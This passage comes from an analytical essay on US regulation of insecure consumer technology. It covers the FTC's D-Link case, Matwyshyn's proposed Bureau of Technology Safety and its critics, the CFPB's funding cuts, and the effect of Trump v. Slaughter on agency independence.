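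The study supports Matwyshyn's claim that buyers usually can't tell how long a product will last. It did not measure how long companies actually provide updates, so it cannot show how many products they abandon early. Disclosure is feasible. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of most connected consumer products to publish a minimum support period.

The stakes are higher if the product is part of someone's body. Matwyshyn imagines injected contact lenses whose maker stops issuing security updates. The wearer could pay to have them removed, keep them and risk an attack, or buy the next version and go through the procedure again.

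### D-Link and insecurity without a known breach

With an abandoned product, the owner knows exactly what has gone wrong. A product that still works but has poor security is harder for the FTC, as it found when it sued the router and camera maker D-Link in January 2017. The complaint alleged several basic failings:

- Some cameras had a built-in username and password, both "guest", that could let strangers watch the video.
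- Some routers had a well-known type of flaw that could let an attacker take control of them remotely.
- A private key that D-Link used to sign its software was on a public website for about six months, so criminals could have passed off their own software as D-Link's.
- D-Link's phone app stored users' login details in readable text.

The FTC charged D-Link with unfairness for failing to take reasonable steps to secure its products. It also charged the company with deception for advertising the products with phrases such as "easy to secure".

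In September 2017 James Donato, a federal judge in California, dismissed the unfairness charge and two of the five deception charges. The FTC had not identified anyone whose camera had been hacked or whose information had been exposed, and Donato thought it had not offered enough facts to show that injury was likely. He found it just as possible, based on the complaint as written, that the products would not harm consumers.

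The judge allowed the FTC to try again and suggested an argument: people who pay for a secure device and get an insecure one have arguably lost money already, and their combined losses could be substantial. Matwyshyn's point about hidden costs is similar, since there too the buyer pays for something the product doesn't provide. The FTC instead continued with its remaining deception charges, so no court decided whether the theory would work.

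D-Link's American subsidiary settled in July 2019 without admitting liability. It agreed to run a software security program for 20 years, including tests for flaws before release and a way for researchers to report them. It also agreed to outside assessments every two years for the first 10 years. The FTC therefore got most of what it could have hoped for from the unfairness charge, but only because D-Link had made claims about security.

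The ruling does not bind other courts or require the FTC to wait for a breach. In 2013 the phone maker HTC settled an unfairness charge over flaws that put users at risk, but because the case settled, no court tested the theory. *D-Link* suggests that a list of serious flaws may not be enough in court. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that criminals were exploiting similar flaws, or that customers had paid more for security they did not get.

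Asking for known victims is a problem because people whose routers have been hacked often never find out. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. But nearly all software has flaws, so the FTC could charge almost any manufacturer if a flaw alone proved likely injury. Donato's demand for more facts was a sensible limit, even if it made this case harder than it should have been.

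Companies that sell insecure products and say nothing about security benefit most, because the FTC has no false promise to challenge. If nobody has reported a break-in either, the unfairness charge faces the same problem as in *D-Link*. Even in the Nomad case, the FTC challenged how the company developed its software only after hackers had exploited a flaw.

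## The proposal for a Bureau of Technology Safety

Matwyshyn's advisory posts at the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had ended by January 2024. In *It's Morning Again in Pennsylvania* (2024), an article for the legal website Lawfare, she urged Congress to create a Bureau of Technology Safety (BoTS) rather than rely only on better teamwork between agencies. BoTS would be a regulator of last resort that could act on unsafe technology when other agencies had left a gap.

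### Why existing law falls short

Matwyshyn thinks companies with poor security may already be liable under consumer protection, securities, contract, medical device and government procurement law, among others, and that the duty to warn applies too. But she argues that this liability is too weak and scattered to change what companies do. Some play "enforcement roulette", leaving flaws unfixed in the hope that agencies short of money will pick another target. Some have refused to fix critical flaws even after the government pointed them out.

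Other harms fall into gaps between agencies' powers, because each agency can act only under its own statutes. The FTC Act generally does not cover nonprofits, for example, so the FTC would struggle to act against a charity that gave away a dangerously insecure app. Companies can also take advantage of poor coordination between agencies when a problem involves several of them.

To show that the problem is getting worse, Matwyshyn cites ransomware attacks on at least 870 critical infrastructure organizations in 2022 and FBI figures in which losses from security-related fraud rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $10.3 billion in 2022. But these numbers don't show that the lack of a regulator is to blame. Much of the fraud involved tricking people, which better products would only partly prevent. She gives no estimate of how many companies play enforcement roulette, though the gamble seems reasonable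 for them when the FTC has typically resolved only a few security cases a year.

Matwyshyn wrote that AI-assisted attacks on the public would become more disturbing and that existing agencies would be unable to expand and coordinate their work enough to keep up. In February 2026 she listed an article, "Exploit Machina", as forthcoming, but no published version is known, so it does not yet add to the case for a new enforcer.

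### What the bureau would do

Matwyshyn compares insecure technology to the risky financial products that led to past crashes, since in both cases companies built new products on top of unsafe old ones. Congress responded to financial crises by creating the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s and the CFPB in the 2010s. She wants a similar agency for technology, with authority over three groups:

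- Organizations above a certain size, including nonprofits, whose poor internal controls create safety risks. The cutoff would be the lowest size threshold in federal merger-reporting rules, which was about $24 million in annual sales or assets in 2024.
- Government contractors with the same kind of failings.
- Anyone who offers a technology product or service to the public in more than one state.

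The last group has no size threshold, so read literally, it would include a volunteer who gives away software online. Congress might well want an exception for such people, but Matwyshyn thinks the bureau's scope makes legal safe harbors unnecessary.

BoTS would have three divisions. When unsafe technology put the public at risk, the enforcement division could seek fines and court orders and refer cases elsewhere. Matwyshyn mentions criminal as well as civil fines, although federal agencies ordinarily have to hand criminal cases to the Department of Justice. Even the civil fines would be a big change from Section 5, which does not let the FTC fine a company for a first violation.

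The policy division would track new dangers, write rules and hear from whistleblowers who had nowhere else to go. The research division would run pilot projects and employ technical experts, whom other agencies could borrow for their investigations.

BoTS would supplement the FTC and the states. If a company sold an insecure baby monitor, the FTC could still challenge its advertising and a state attorney general could still sue under state law. BoTS could step in if neither acted, or if the flaw also endangered other networks. One drawback is that a company might face three investigations over one flaw. Matwyshyn expects BoTS to coordinate the agencies, but she doesn't say who would settle their disagreements.

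She also considered whether an existing agency could do the job, but rejected the most obvious candidate, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This agency is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect systems such as power and water. Many unsafe products have nothing to do with critical infrastructure, and BoTS would need people with experience in financial fraud, consumer protection and free speech law.

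Some of her other ideas would not depend on the new bureau, including an "Internet Epidemic Service" to help hospitals during ransomware attacks, starting with rural ones. One team would get the hospital working again, another would fix its worst weaknesses, and a third would prepare it to manage its own security. A fine would do little for a small hospital that cannot afford security staff, so the service seems a useful addition to enforcement.

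### Threat modeling and the burden of proof

Matwyshyn wants every organization to practice threat modeling, as security experts already do. This means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would happen if they succeeded. Matwyshyn would also have them document this work, test their systems and record their progress in fixing old weaknesses.

She would add a second review, of public safety and the organization's own legal risk. It has three factors, which she calls "security CHI": the context in which people use the technology, the harm it could do, and the intent or knowledge of those who build, deploy and maintain it.

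For the home camera whose password the owner cannot change, the context is a private home, perhaps a child's bedroom, and the harm includes spying and burglary. If a researcher had told the maker about the password a year earlier, the maker's knowledge would count heavily against it. The same password on a garden thermometer would matter much less, unless an attacker could use the thermometer to reach the rest of the home network.

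An organization that failed to keep accurate records of both reviews, in line with security industry best practice, would be presumed not to have taken due care and would have to prove otherwise. At present the FTC has to show that a company's security was unreasonable, often with evidence that only the company holds, so the change would help an enforcer considerably.

A presumption about care would not necessarily have saved the FTC's unfairness charge against D-Link, because the charge failed over likely injury, which the presumption would not prove. Congress would also have to let the Bureau of Technology Safety act on a dangerous flaw before anyone could identify a victim.

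The presumption could encourage companies to produce more paperwork without improving their products. Matwyshyn partly addresses this by making knowledge one of the three factors, since a company that documented a serious danger and ignored it would have created evidence against itself. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its records vague. BoTS would need technical staff and money to check whether companies kept honest records.

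According to the article, the White House could announce the presumption. An announcement might influence how agencies choose cases, but it could not by itself change who has to prove what in court. That would take a statute, a valid rule or a change in the case law.

### Critics who think the FTC has too much power

Other lawyers have nearly the opposite complaint about the FTC. Stegmaier (2014), a lawyer who advised businesses and regularly appeared before the FTC, told a House committee in *The Federal Trade Commission and its Section 5 Authority* that the agency was holding companies to standards it had never clearly set.

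Stegmaier relied on a test from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Under this test, a company acting in good faith must be able to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what an agency expects. Section 5 doesn't mention data security. FTC complaints list several failings that were unreasonable "taken together", so other companies cannot tell whether any one of them would be illegal alone. The FTC's guide for businesses made 36 detailed recommendations without specifying which the law required.

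The FTC had argued that security varied too much between companies, and changed too quickly, for detailed rules. Stegmaier found this mystifying, because an agency that cannot define reasonable security can hardly claim to have given notice of it. The *Wyndham* ruling on fair notice weakened the constitutional side of this objection a year later, but businesses still had to work out what to do in practice.

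In *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, Becker (2020) thinks the FTC also judges companies with too much hindsight. After a breach, its staff look for precautions that would have prevented it and then call it unreasonable not to have taken them. LabMD had firewalls, antivirus software and staff training, but the FTC pursued it over a file-sharing program that these safeguards had missed. A company with much worse security might never hear from the FTC if nobody broke in.

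Becker overstates this a little, since the FTC also acted against HTC and D-Link without a known breach. Stegmaier cited HTC as a sign that the agency had become too aggressive. But Becker's complaint is similar to Matwyshyn's, because both think luck affects which companies get caught. Matwyshyn is concerned about careless companies that escape, while Becker is concerned about fairly careful ones that get caught. Both could easily happen at an agency that had only about 40 people working on data security in 2019.

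The technology policy group TechFreedom is more worried about how broadly the FTC could interpret the word "unfair". In 1978 the FTC proposed banning television advertising to young children, partly because it considered the advertising unfair. Congress blocked the plan in 1980 and later wrote the three-part unfairness test into law. Szóka (2022), in *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*, warns that even this narrower standard remains "dangerously elastic".

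Szóka, TechFreedom's president, was responding to the FTC's early plans for broad rules on how companies collect, use and protect data. He argued that Congress should decide much of this. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of vast economic or political importance. He also objected that the FTC supports its reading of Section 5 by citing settlements, which contain only its own earlier assertions.

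Even so, Szóka thought that if the FTC was going to write any rules, data security was the best subject for them. He wanted rules based on unfairness to focus on clear injuries to people's money, health or safety. Those are largely the harms Matwyshyn emphasizes, so their views are closer on dangerous products than on the FTC's powers in general.

### What a new law could fix

A statute creating BoTS would largely answer the major questions objection, because Congress would have said explicitly that it wanted an agency to regulate technology safety. The statute would also help give companies fair notice. To write a rule under Section 5, the FTC must use a slow procedure that lets interested parties testify and sometimes cross-examine witnesses. BoTS would use the ordinary federal process of publishing a draft and considering comments, so companies could see what a rule required before anyone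 accused them of breaking it.

Whether this would satisfy Becker depends on the wording. Matwyshyn wants BoTS to protect people from "unsafe and untrustworthy" technology, which is no more precise than "unfair". If Congress stopped there, it would still leave the difficult choices to an agency. Her threat-modeling requirement is more concrete, but it refers to industry best practice, which changes and which experts may dispute.

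Becker wants Congress to adopt one existing industry standard as a minimum. The FTC could then write extra rules only for new threats or for industries with unusual risks. Companies would find this more predictable, but Congress can be slow to update a law. If a statute had required regular password changes, for example, companies might have had to keep enforcing them long after the FTC dropped the idea.

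People who oppose a new technology regulator on principle would object to the proposal however it was worded. RealClearPolicy's *No New Tech Bureaucracy* (2020), an opinion piece that predates Matwyshyn's proposal, rejects a powerful new federal agency of this kind as European-style regulation. In *FTC Stakeholder Perspectives*, Szóka and Owens (2017) argued more narrowly to a Senate subcommittee that the FTC's procedures mattered more than new agencies or laws. They wanted the FTC to do more research, give clearer guidance and take more cases to court.

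Congress could also answer several of these objections by improving the FTC along the lines of Matwyshyn's 2019 plan. That would probably be cheaper and quicker than starting an agency, although Congress would also have to extend the FTC's authority to nonprofits. The case for BoTS therefore depends heavily on whether a separate agency would work better, and the CFPB's recent history is not encouraging.

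### What happened to the CFPB

Matwyshyn modeled BoTS on the CFPB, with a director at the top and funding that Congress doesn't have to approve each year. The CFPB gets its funding from the Federal Reserve. When she wrote, the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to this arrangement, and she made her plan conditional on the outcome. The Court upheld the CFPB's funding in May 2024.

The comparison between BoTS and the CFPB is inexact. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, the CFPB took over many powers that seven agencies had shared. BoTS would leave other agencies' powers in place, so it would have a harder job coordinating them.

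The CFPB's funding also proved less secure than the Court's ruling might suggest. In July 2025 Congress lowered the maximum the CFPB could request to $446 million, down from $785.4 million the year before, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns staff of upcoming layoffs due to GOP funding cuts*. Public Citizen's *Congressional analysis details CFPB's dire financial state* reports that the acting director, Russell Vought, refused to ask for more money that fiscal year. In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers advised that the Federal Reserve could not transfer any more. Government Executive's *CFPB staves off furloughs after receiving funding* (2026) reported that the CFPB nevertheless received enough to operate through March 2026.

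The CFPB's work had already shrunk. Between February and August 2025, it issued stop-work orders, closed examinations of companies and ended some enforcement cases, GAO found. It also fired staff, and the administration at one point tried to cut up to 90% of its workforce. A later plan would remove 618 people, or about 53%, according to Banking Dive. The cuts would fall hardest on enforcement staff. *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, says the administration wanted to eliminate 80% of them.

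In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the administration immediately carry out its revised plan to cut CFPB staff, and sent the plan to a trial judge for review. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog staff* (2026) puts the cut at about two-thirds, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts it at about half of the remaining workforce. Judges can delay layoffs, but they generally cannot make an agency's leaders bring cases.

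Funding from outside the annual budget protects an agency from a yearly fight over money. But it doesn't stop a later Congress from changing the law, and it doesn't help much if the director doesn't want the money. A BoTS funded the same way would have both weaknesses.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Matwyshyn also called for BoTS to be independent. The CFPB was already an awkward model for this, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could fire its director at will. The FTC had more protection, because under the FTC Act the president could remove the five commissioners who ran it only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

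President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of the legal grounds for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it investigates companies, enforces about 80 statutes and writes binding rules, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

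Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling affects agencies besides the FTC, including those that protect people from unsafe products, where Trump had also fired Democratic members. In 2018 and 2019, Matwyshyn had looked to one of these, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, to act on insecure devices.

The ruling's practical effect on security cases is harder to judge. Lawyers at the firm Weil write in *Same as the Old Boss* that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's priorities, and that the ruling's importance will depend on future presidents. The FTC continued its data security work after Trump fired the two Democrats, bringing cases against Illuminate and Nomad.

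Congress could still create BoTS and keep it separate from Homeland Security, but an agency with the enforcement powers Matwyshyn describes would almost certainly have a leader whom the president could fire. This is a particular problem for a regulator of last resort. BoTS could fill the gap if the FTC ignored a dangerous product because it lacked authority or expertise, but if the FTC did so because the president didn't want a case, the same president could tell BoTS not to bring one.

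State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so Matwyshyn's decision to preserve their powers looks more important now than it did in 2024. They may lack the technical staff for difficult cases, and BoTS could help them only as long as its leaders were willing.

Nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create BoTS, and no federal official appears to have endorsed the proposal. Matwyshyn based it on the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which called for shifting more liability onto companies that sell insecure software. That administration left office a year after her article appeared.
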